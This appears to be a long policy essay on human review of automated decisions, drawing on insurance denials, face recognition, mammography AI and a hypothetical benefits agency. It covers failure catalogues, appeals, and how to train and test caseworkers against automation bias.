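Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Cigna's letter called the test "not medically necessary" and carried a medical director's signature, so he could not have known that PxDx was involved.

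The letter announcing a decision should disclose that a machine-learning system contributed to it. Otherwise, the recipient will assume that someone weighed her circumstances and may think it pointless to repeat them. The letter should also give a reason that she can answer with evidence. For example, a benefits agency could write: "Your employer reported £3,000 more than you declared in March. If this was a single payment, send us the payslip or call this number."

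A different Cigna doctor reviewed van Terheyden's first appeal and upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was the way to establish one. A new reviewer therefore helps only if she decides the original question again from the start. At the agency, she should read the claimant's evidence before the first caseworker's notes, and she shouldn't see the model's score. She must also be able to restore the payment without permission from the team that stopped it.

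Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. By then seven months had passed since the test. He could wait that long for $350, but a claimant can't wait that long for rent money, so the agency should keep paying while it considers an appeal. Some people who were rightly suspended will appeal to gain time. If an overpaid claim costs £25 a week and an appeal takes four weeks, each of these appeals costs the agency £100. A wrongful suspension does £1,000 of harm. If continued payment prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile when more than one appellant in eleven was wrongly suspended.

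Finally, someone has to send the result to whoever maintains the system, as the insurer did after the dispute over radiation therapy. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. Appeals overturned its refusals 97% of the time, which gave it many cases to learn from. The inspector general asked the Medicare agency to address breakdowns in the insurers' initial reviews, and the agency did not explicitly agree or disagree.

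### Appeal or earlier review

Appeals cost little in total because few people make them. If the agency suspended all 600 flagged claims and a tenth of the 240 wrongly suspended households appealed, it would hear 24 of their appeals and correct about 19 mistakes. At a hypothetical £100 per hearing, this would cost £2,400, plus the cost of hearing appeals from claimants it had rightly suspended. Reviewing all 600 files before suspension would cost £12,000, but a team that caught 60% of the mistakes would spare 144 households. Each correction would cost about £83 through earlier review and at least £125 through appeal. Earlier correction is also worth more because the household never misses a payment.

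Relying on appeals is more reasonable when a mistake is easy to notice and undo, as with a frozen bank card. Cigna could fairly say that PxDx met part of this test, since the patients had already been treated and the bills were small. But a former executive said insurers know patients "will grumble but still write a check". Appeals move the work from the insurer, which has staff for it, to a patient who must learn the rules for a single bill, and the insurer keeps the money if she gives up.

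Appeals are a much worse substitute for earlier review when the person is frail or delay causes harm. When insurers refused care after a hospital stay, that care was delayed by five to six days on average. Insurers refused 40% of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Many of those residents would struggle to appeal from a hospital bed.

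Vought's memorandum tells US agencies to avoid unnecessary burdens on people who seek a remedy. The benefits agency could go further and phone claimants before suspending their benefits. Ten-minute calls to all 600 would take all of its 100 hours, but calling only those whose records show a sudden jump in income would take far less time and would reach people who might never have written to complain.

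## What reviewers must learn about edge cases and failure modes

The benefits agency can learn from successful appeals that its model mishandles back wages. But a caseworker can use that knowledge only if someone writes down how to recognise the mistake in a case file, how to confirm it and what to do next. A failure catalogue is a list of such entries for one system. The agency should write the catalogue before it plans any training course, because general advice to stay sceptical gives a caseworker nothing specific to look for.

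### Where the entries come from

Reviewers can start with the system's own errors, broken down by group and by condition, such as the language of a document or the source of an income figure. Broad groups can hide high error rates in smaller ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British police use to compare a photo of an unknown person with stored custody photos. The searches were for people who were not in the database, so every match was false. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The last figure combines 0.4% for Black men with 9.9% for Black women. Analysing ethnicity and gender separately would not have shown that Black women had by far the highest rate.

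Reviewers can also learn about failure modes from the system limits that the provider states. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe these limits to deployers, and a guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, links this duty to the overseer's need to understand the system. But the description may have gaps. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model may never receive the technical information it should pass on. A deployer should therefore ask what the training data contained and treat anything missing from it as a likely source of errors.

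Incident and appeal records contain details that tests leave out. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the court documents on Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face recognition search. The police analyst searched with a poor surveillance image. Williams's expired driving licence photo came ninth in a list of 243 candidates, his current licence photo did not appear in the list, and a second program returned neither photo. A reviewer could learn to recognise each of these signs. However, appeal records are a poor guide to how often a failure happens, because they mostly contain mistakes that people noticed and could explain.

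Cases on which experts disagree need sorting before they go into the catalogue. Suppose two of the agency's investigators separately decide the same 200 old claims and disagree about 20. Where one of them overlooked a document, the claim will make a good practice case. Where they disagree about whether redundancy pay counts as income, there is no error for a caseworker to spot, and the agency has to settle the rule first.

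Finally, engineers can probe the system with unusual inputs. They might take a settled claim, add a single payment of £3,000 or swap the claimant's first name and surname, and see whether the score changes. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) reports a similar test on computer-generated faces, in which the researchers gradually altered brightness, contrast, blur, angle and resolution. As blur increased or resolution fell, the software missed more true matches. False matches were most common when the images were close to their original quality, so reviewers cannot assume that a match from a clear photo is correct. Probing can show that a failure is possible, but it is less useful for estimating how often the failure happens. The database in this experiment, for example, held only 167 faces, while a police database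 can hold millions.

### Where the sign appears

The agency should sort its entries by where the sign of each failure appears, because this determines who can act on it. Some signs are in the case file, such as a payslip that shows back wages. The caseworker can find others only by consulting another source. For example, an address that is two years out of date looks the same on her screen as a current one, so she won't find the mistake unless she asks the claimant. Teaching her about old addresses won't help if she has no time to call.

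A few failures show up only across many cases. Suppose four caseworkers share the agency's 400 monthly flags, and 45% of the flags on single parents are mistaken, compared with 25% of those on other households. In a month, one caseworker reviews about 25 flags on single parents, 11 of them mistaken, and 75 on other households, 19 of them mistaken. Even if she later learned which flags were mistaken, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two error rates would run from about −2 to 42 percentage points, a range that includes zero. The agency would need six months of files from the whole team, 2,400 in all, to narrow the interval to between 16 and 24 points.

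Telling her about the difference wouldn't help her either, because she still wouldn't know which 11 of the 25 single parents the model has wrongly flagged. It could even do harm. If she found nothing new in two files, she would have to rely on the group averages. Under the agency's rule of suspending only when about 70% sure, she would then keep paying the single parent and suspend the couple, on identical evidence. The agency should correct the model instead of asking caseworkers to compensate for it by treating families differently.

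Slow drift is just as hard for a single reviewer to notice. If the share of mistaken flags rises steadily from 30% to 36% over a year, a caseworker who reads 100 flagged files a month will see the monthly number of mistakes grow by about one every two months. An analyst who compares all 1,200 flags from the first quarter with the 1,200 from the last could just about detect the change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often check medical AI by hand, at irregular intervals, using average performance. Such checks can miss a decline that affects only some patients.

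The analyst is therefore responsible for the entries on group differences and drift. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat fairness between groups as something to monitor across many decisions. Caseworkers can help by recording their reasons in a consistent form so that the analyst can count them.

A statistical check also needs someone willing to act on the result. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a stricter setting eliminated false matches but reduced the share of searches that found the right person from nearly all to 91.9%. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police forces argued against a measure that addressed the bias after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

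### Six entries for the benefits agency

| Failure mode | Where the sign appears | Cause | Sign | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back wages | Case file | Model treats a single payment as regular income | One month far above the rest | Read the payslip | Continue payment; report the fault |
| Averaged income | Case file | System divides a year's earnings by twelve | Identical monthly income for a seasonal worker | Compare payslips month by month | Recalculate from actual months |
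| Merged identities | Case file | Records system joins two people with the same name | Two full-time jobs or two homes at once | Confirm date of birth and national insurance number with each employer | Continue payment; separate the records; reopen both people's past decisions |
| Out-of-date record | Another source | Another department sends changes late | Often none; sometimes an old date | Ask the claimant, then the department | Correct the record and reassess |
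| Mistranslated document | Another source | Translation tool turns "yearly" into "monthly" | Often none; sometimes pay that doesn't fit the job | Have a translator read the original | Correct the figure; recheck the tool's other translations |
| Higher error rate for one group | Many cases | Few such households in the training data, or biased past investigations | None in a single file | Analyst compares settled cases by group | Analyst corrects or restricts the model; agency reopens affected cases |

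If a person's declared income and the system's figures match for the year but differ by month, a caseworker should immediately suspect that the system has averaged the income. Suppose a hotel worker earns £2,000 a month from April to September and nothing in the other six months. She truthfully declares no income in January, but the system divides her £12,000 by twelve and flags £1,000 as undeclared. Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged income over a year.

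Merged identities are rarer but need a broader response. If the system has added a stranger's wages to one claimant's record, those wages may be missing from the stranger's own. A caseworker who corrects only the claimant's record would leave the stranger's wrong.

Every entry for caseworkers ends with an action they have the authority to take. "Take care with seasonal workers" would not be a usable entry because it leaves out what to compare and when to stop.

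A catalogue may also lead reviewers to overlook problems it doesn't list. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity because they had been asked whether the patient had melanoma. Because an edge case may match no entry in the catalogue, the caseworker should finish each file with an open question, such as "Does anything else here look odd?" If the answer is yes, they should get more evidence rather than force the case into the nearest category.

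### Face matching

A reviewer can see that an image is poor but may misjudge how much that matters. Merino and colleagues asked people to compare a clear photo with a low-resolution one and decide whether both showed the same person. When the low-resolution photo had ten pixels between the pupils, participants were right 50.7% of the time, but their average confidence was 77%. At five pixels, they were right 35.9% of the time, with average confidence of 70.7%. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be higher, but a reviewer clearly can't rely on feeling sure. She should measure the distance between the pupils and reject any image below a fixed minimum. The study cites forensic guidance that sets the minimum for software at 64 pixels, and only under ideal conditions.

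A lookalike is more dangerous because both photos may be excellent. The larger the database, the more closely some stranger in it is likely to resemble the person in the photo. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, tested the effect on witnesses. The 104 participants memorised a face and then looked at six photos, one of which was the software's best match from a database that did not contain the right person. They picked this innocent lookalike in about 8% of lineups with a database of 500 images, 9% with 5,000 and 20% with 24,000. All the faces were of Black men, and the largest database came from a later version of the photo collection, so the exact increase may not apply elsewhere. The search that led to Williams's arrest covered about 49 million images.

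Strict settings also leave reviewers with harder cases. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people false matches from four commercial algorithms. Participants accepted 8.5% of the false matches at looser settings and 21% at the strictest ones. Strict settings would still lead to fewer accepted false matches overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would accept roughly 90. At one in 100,000, they would see ten false matches and accept about two. But at the strict setting, a reviewer has more reason to doubt her own visual judgment of each match.

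Looking longer at two similar faces may not settle whether they belong to the same person. The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as an alibi or phone records. A new Indiana law applies this idea to witnesses. If police identify a suspect by face recognition, they cannot hold a lineup unless other evidence also supports the suspicion.

### Medical imaging

A new scanner can change an AI system's scores without making any image look wrong. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of device. They first used one threshold for all three types and then a separate threshold for each. The table counts cancers that radiologists had already found in ordinary screening.

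| Device | Exams flagged, one threshold | Cancers not flagged, one threshold | Cancers not flagged, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A radiologist who saw one low score on a Philips image would have had no reason to blame the device, but someone who counted flags by device could have noticed the problem within weeks, before anyone knew which women had cancer. The provider's information also contained a warning, because an executive said that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. Separate thresholds helped only partly, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the system. The numbers of cancers are small, but a hospital with a Philips device would be reckless to wait for more cases before acting.

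Rare diseases pose a different difficulty because a system's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it can detect them. If one scan in 10,000 shows a certain disease, a test on 20,000 scans will include about two that show it, and a system that misses both will have almost the same overall accuracy as one that finds them. The signs of a missed disease are often outside the image, in symptoms that a "normal" result doesn't explain. The radiologist should then check the patient's history and other tests, and refer the scan to a specialist. She should also know what the system was built to detect. If engineers built it to detect bleeding, a "normal" result is not evidence that a rare tumour is absent.

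### Case summaries by language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing likely next words, so it can add a plausible detail that no document contains. A summary of a claimant's file might state that she returned to work on 3 March when the file only mentions an interview that day. An invented detail usually reads as smoothly as a true one. A caseworker can catch it by looking in the original file for a passage that supports each statement affecting the decision. If the caseworker can't find one, they should discard the statement and stop relying on the rest of the summary.

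An omitted fact is harder to catch because the summary contains no sentence to check. Shin gave four language models 64 constructed radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8%, 9%, 48% and 53% of cases. When told to report all significant findings, they mentioned it in nearly all cases. The models could therefore report the finding, but the narrower instruction led them to leave it out.

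This is a preprint by a single researcher, who used AI models to judge most of the answers. One of the seven models in the wider study also reliably reported dangers anyway. Still, the agency can easily apply the lesson by not asking only for a summary of the claimant's income, which might omit a letter about her eviction. In a test of 24 cases, a second model with an open instruction restored every omitted finding. That is too few cases to justify skipping the original documents, so the caseworker should still read them before she suspends a payment.

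### Choosing practice cases

A random set of practice files will often contain none of the most harmful failures. If merged identities affect one flag in 200, a set of 40 random files has an 82% chance of including no example. The agency could add ten examples, but trainees might then expect the problem in one of every five files.

Wrong expectations about how often flags are mistaken would affect reviewers' decisions. At the agency, 30% of flags are mistaken, so a caseworker who has learned nothing from a file should be 70% sure that the claim is overpaid. If half the flags in her practice set were mistaken, she would start at 50% and release too many true overpayments. If only a tenth were mistaken, she would start at 90% and suspend people on almost no evidence. In the face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, nine of each participant's twelve pairs showed different people. Participants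 failed to recognise a third of the pairs that showed the same person, and the researchers caution that the mix may have biased participants towards answering "different".

The agency can avoid this by keeping two sets of files. The first is for teaching trainees to recognise failures. It deliberately contains too many of them and should be labelled as such. For each of the five entries that caseworkers can use, it might hold two mistaken flags and two correct flags that look similar. For example, two claimants might each receive £3,000 in March, one as back wages and the other as the first month's pay from a better job. If trainees saw only the back-wages file, they would learn that any sudden rise in income means the model is wrong. A few more files should match no entry.

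The second set teaches reviewers how often failures occur. It consists of 100 randomly chosen recent flags that investigators have settled, of which about 30 will be mistaken. The set will probably contain no merged identities because they are rare, so each catalogue entry should state how often the failure occurs and how much harm it does. The agency should multiply frequency by harm to choose which rare failures to include. A failure that happens twice a month and costs a household £10,000 deserves as much practice as one that happens twenty times and costs £1,000. AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test its users, and the catalogue can supply realistic errors for it.

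### When an update makes the catalogue obsolete

An improved model can make new mistakes. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran 117,709 Norwegian mammograms through an old and a new version of the same product. The new version gave its highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, up from 642, but 11 cancers that had the highest score under the old version lost it. Among the 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, the number with the highest score only fell from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers had lost that score and 23 had gained it, so nearly a quarter had changed category. The new version also gave its highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, 963 compared with 774. A radiologist trained on the old version's mistakes would have been looking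 for some that the new version no longer made.

The agency should test the catalogue again whenever it retrains the model, moves the threshold, changes a data source or amends a benefit rule. It should also do so when it replaces one product with an equally accurate one, because in Edakoth and colleagues' study the share of false matches that reviewers accepted varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. Some changes are easy to miss, such as a software update that could alter a scanner's images as much as replacing the scanner would. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found differing image-processing versions and settings across 498 British systems, though it did not measure their effect on AI.

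Before switching versions, the analyst can run both on the same 500 settled claims, including the practice cases. Suppose they disagree on 40, of which the new version gets 30 right and 10 wrong. At fifteen minutes per file, reading the 40 takes ten hours. The analyst can then see from the 30 correct results which entries to retire, and may find new ones to add among the 10 errors.

An entry can do harm if it stays in use after the fault it describes is fixed. Suppose engineers fix the back-wages problem by making the model ignore any payment that an employer labels "one-off". Some employers give that label to a bonus they pay every month, so the model now misses real overpayments. A caseworker who still follows the old entry will miss them too when checking sampled unflagged files.

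Each entry therefore needs a date and the version it applies to, and each output should show which version produced it. Large organisations can easily lose track of which version is in use. After the Home Office announced a pilot of a new face-recognition algorithm, a committee of the UK Parliament had to ask whether police outside the pilot were still using the old one. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) describes recommendations that imaging departments keep an inventory of versions, test each tool locally and decide in advance when to stop using it. It adds that monitoring outputs alone can show that performance has changed but not why, so departments should also monitor the incoming images. For the benefits agency, that would mean checking each month whether employers' records still arrive on time and in the same format.

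## Training, testing and refreshing reviewers

A caseworker who has read the failure catalogue may still approve a mistaken flag. The benefits agency needs to select people who can review claims, let them practise without the model, and then teach them how the model fails. Next, they should practise on both correct and mistaken flags, with immediate feedback. They should then pass a test, work under supervision and take regular refreshers. The order matters because a caseworker can't tell that the model has misread a payslip until she can read one herself.

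### Selecting people who can do the task

Experience in a job does not guarantee skill at it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software picked faces that resembled an applicant's photo, and participants decided whether any showed the same person. Students made errors in over half the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

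The examiners' employers had selected, trained and mentored them, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference. A short course is unlikely to explain it. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, tested four courses for people who compare faces professionally. Courses of an hour or half a day produced no measurable improvement, and the gains from three-day courses were small and inconsistent.

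Selection probably matters less for benefit claims, because reading a payslip depends more on rules that people can learn. This skill is also easy to test. The agency could give each prospective reviewer 20 settled claims, ten of them overpaid, without the model's output, and require at least 14 correct answers. Someone guessing would have about a 6% chance of passing. Long-serving staff should take the test too.

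### Learning the task without the model

Trainees who see the model's flags from the first day may learn to confirm flags rather than assess claims. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes a randomised study by researchers at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted engineers averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors, which reviewers have to do. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result, but a quiz on one task can't show whether the gap lasts.

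*AI as Teammate* (2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, describes a further risk, mis-skilling. A learner who knows something about a task, but not enough to check the AI, accepts its plausible errors as facts. A trainee at the agency who saw the model repeatedly flag large payments might conclude that back wages count as regular income.

She should therefore start with settled claims, deciding each one from only the payslips, the employer's records and the agency's rules. After each decision, she sees the investigators' answer and the document that settled the claim. Medical education offers some support for using practice files instead of live ones. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite 2011 research in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. They caution that exercises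 may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

### Practising on the model's mistakes

People check a system more carefully after they have seen it fail than after a warning that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told one group that the aid could be wrong and let the other experience wrong diagnoses during training. They recorded how much of the relevant information each participant examined before accepting a diagnosis. The second group examined more of it, though still not all. The experiment was too small to establish how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent.

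Explaining automation bias to reviewers can also help, but perhaps with only one kind of error. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) varied the instructions they gave to people working alone or in pairs on a simulated flight task. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong directive, which at least gave them something to check, but no less likely to miss a problem that the automated aid failed to report. Pairs did no better than individuals. Training alone is therefore unlikely to make the agency's caseworkers look for overpayments in claims that the model didn't flag, so the agency also needs to send them some of those claims.

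In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues taught people where a particular system fails, which neither earlier experiment did. Their software searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Participants then practised on examples and learned the rule for each group. Their accuracy at spotting traffic lights in photographs rose by about five percentage points, but the same method brought no clear gain on a question-answering task.

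The systems in these three experiments are outdated, so their error rates don't apply to current ones. People's reactions to a system that is usually right are less likely to have changed. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better systems may therefore make practice on wrong outputs more necessary, because reviewers will seldom see an error in their normal work.

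None of these results isolates the effect of immediate feedback. The argument for it is that a caseworker may wait months to learn whether a real decision was right, or may never find out. In a practice case, she can see the answer as soon as she decides, along with the payslip that proves it and the catalogue entry that applies. She needs feedback on correct flags that she overturns as well as on mistaken flags that she confirms. If the trainer mentions only the model's errors, the caseworker may simply learn to distrust the model.

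### What general AI literacy achieves

General AI literacy courses teach how AI systems work, why they make mistakes and how to question their answers. A trial from summer 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that people who have taken one can still be misled.

The trial's participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

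Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the three cases with errors was about 23 points.

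The trial can't show that the course was useless. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specified that all the doctors would complete the training before taking part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Doctors without the course might have done even worse. But 20 hours of general training clearly did not make it safe to rely on these doctors to catch the errors.

Some of the remaining problem may be easier to fix by changing what reviewers see on screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its recommendations were again wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group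 scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both trials are reported in preprints, and neither compared general AI literacy training with training on one system's mistakes.

More encouraging evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which teaches its cadets about AI. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

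| Result with AI advice, easier aircraft | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public changed about 11.5% of theirs either way.

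The researchers didn't randomly assign people to attend West Point. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to far more people. The cadets also got 77% right in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. They still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and experience of AI. In that analysis, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have protected them, which could be their military training or the way West Point selects its students.

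The cadets rejected correct advice as often as the public did. Training that reduces automation bias may therefore not reduce false overrides, so an agency has to measure both.

General AI literacy training is still useful as an introduction. Caseworkers should know that a score of 0.99 is not a finding and that a language model can invent a date, but an hour or two is probably enough to teach this. If the agency has 20 hours per person, each caseworker can spend the rest reviewing more than 70 practice files from the agency's own model, at fifteen minutes each. This is also closer to what the US federal memorandum requires, which is training specific to the system.

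### The test and the first live cases

The agency should test whether each trainee can catch errors, since a certificate of attendance does not show this. It should draw 100 settled flags at random from those the trainee has not seen. About 30 will be mistaken, the same share as in her real work.

The agency then calculates her catch rate and her false override rate. The two matter almost equally at its invented prices. Of its 400 flags a month, 120 are mistaken, so raising the team's catch rate by one percentage point is worth £1,200 a month, while raising the false override rate by one point costs £1,120. Examiners can therefore subtract the false override rate from the catch rate to get a simple overall score. A reviewer who confirms every flag scores zero, as does one who overturns every flag, and one who overturns 30% at random scores zero on average.

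A reasonable pass mark is a catch rate of at least 60% and a false override rate of at most 10%, the rates of the better team in the earlier example. In a test with 30 mistaken flags and 70 correct ones, a trainee has to catch at least 18 of the mistaken flags and overturn no more than seven of the correct ones. Luck matters a good deal in a test of this size. A trainee whose true rates were exactly 60% and 10% would fail about two times in three, so anyone who narrowly fails should get a second attempt on new files.

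The random files may not include any rare failures, so the test also needs a separate set of twelve files. Half should contain failures such as merged identities, and the other half should contain correct flags that look similar. If most trainees get the same file wrong, the agency should suspect an unclear rule or a missing document before it blames the trainees.

The next step is supervised work. Other fields offer precedents for this but little proof that it works. White and colleagues recommended mentoring partly because their facial examiners had received it. Gan and Gan report that US reactor operators who have worked too few recent shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming their duties. These examples don't show how much supervision a caseworker needs.

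The supervisor should decide each claim before she sees the trainee's answer, because otherwise she may simply approve it. When they disagree, the claimant's payment continues until they resolve the case. The supervisor should also ask for the document that supports each decision, even the correct ones, since a trainee can reach the right answer by guessing.

### Does skill fade when a system does the work?

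The best-known evidence that people lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors are often judged by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared this share at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths, counting only colonoscopies performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

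The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. Patients could have differed between the two periods, and the season changed. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* reports that the doctors also performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI arrived, and they may have paid less attention to each one. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports a detection rate of 25.3% in examinations with AI, which was also below the 28.4% from before its introduction, although AI normally raises detection. Tired doctors, healthier patients, or a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the AI's help could explain both falls.

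A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

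| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate was also higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. The trial could have missed a moderate loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

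The two studies also tested for skill loss under different conditions. The Polish doctors were using AI on other patients during the same months, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. The last phase of their trial gave the doctors regular unaided practice, so any skill they had lost could have returned while the researchers were measuring it.

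Okumura and colleagues studied examinations done without AI during three years when AI was also in use, and found no decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas improved faster. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the three studies make such a loss plausible but don't establish how large or common it is.

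Aviation has a longer record. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. They also cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. The second finding is more worrying for the agency because reviewing a benefit claim is almost entirely cognitive.

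### The case for regular unaided work

Reviewers need their own skill whenever the system is wrong. In colonoscopy, unaided skill matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or misses something. At the benefits agency, 30% of flags are mistaken, and in those cases the caseworker has to reach the right answer despite the flag.

Gan and Gan add that future skill equals the skill that survives plus the skill gained from new practice that has taken effect. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each month and retraining takes four months to work. They must start with 1.37 units of skill to have one unit left in the last month before the retraining takes effect, since 1.37 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1. An organisation that waits for a failure before it retrains anyone will therefore be short of skill when it needs it.

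In their model, a better automated checker can leave an organisation less prepared for the checker's failure. In one numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it stops paying for routine practice, and its staff detect 21.5% when the checker fails. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps its staff in practice, and detects 86.8% of errors normally and 75% when the checker fails. These figures depend on assumptions about costs and loss of skill that nobody has measured in a real office. The incentive is real, though, because a manager can easily cut practice that seems to achieve nothing.

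Some regulators already require recent practice. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged but did not require airlines to include manual flying in their operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not specify how they should stay competent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that employers should have to provide structured practice without the system.

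The evidence on loss of skill is mixed, so the best reason for having caseworkers do some unaided work is that it is cheap and measures their skill. A caseworker's results with the model can't show how well she would do without it. If each of the agency's four caseworkers decides ten settled claims a month without seeing the model's output, the work takes ten hours and costs £800 a month in total, which is less than the harm of one wrongful suspension. This would show the agency whether their skill is fading, and the practice may help to prevent it. Research on pilots suggests that a little practice every month is better than a long course once a year.

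### A syllabus for the benefits agency

The table shows the programme for one caseworker, assuming fifteen minutes per file. Numbers marked with an asterisk are judgements. The share of wrong outputs in random sets follows from the agency's own error rate.

| Step | Hours | Files | Wrong outputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
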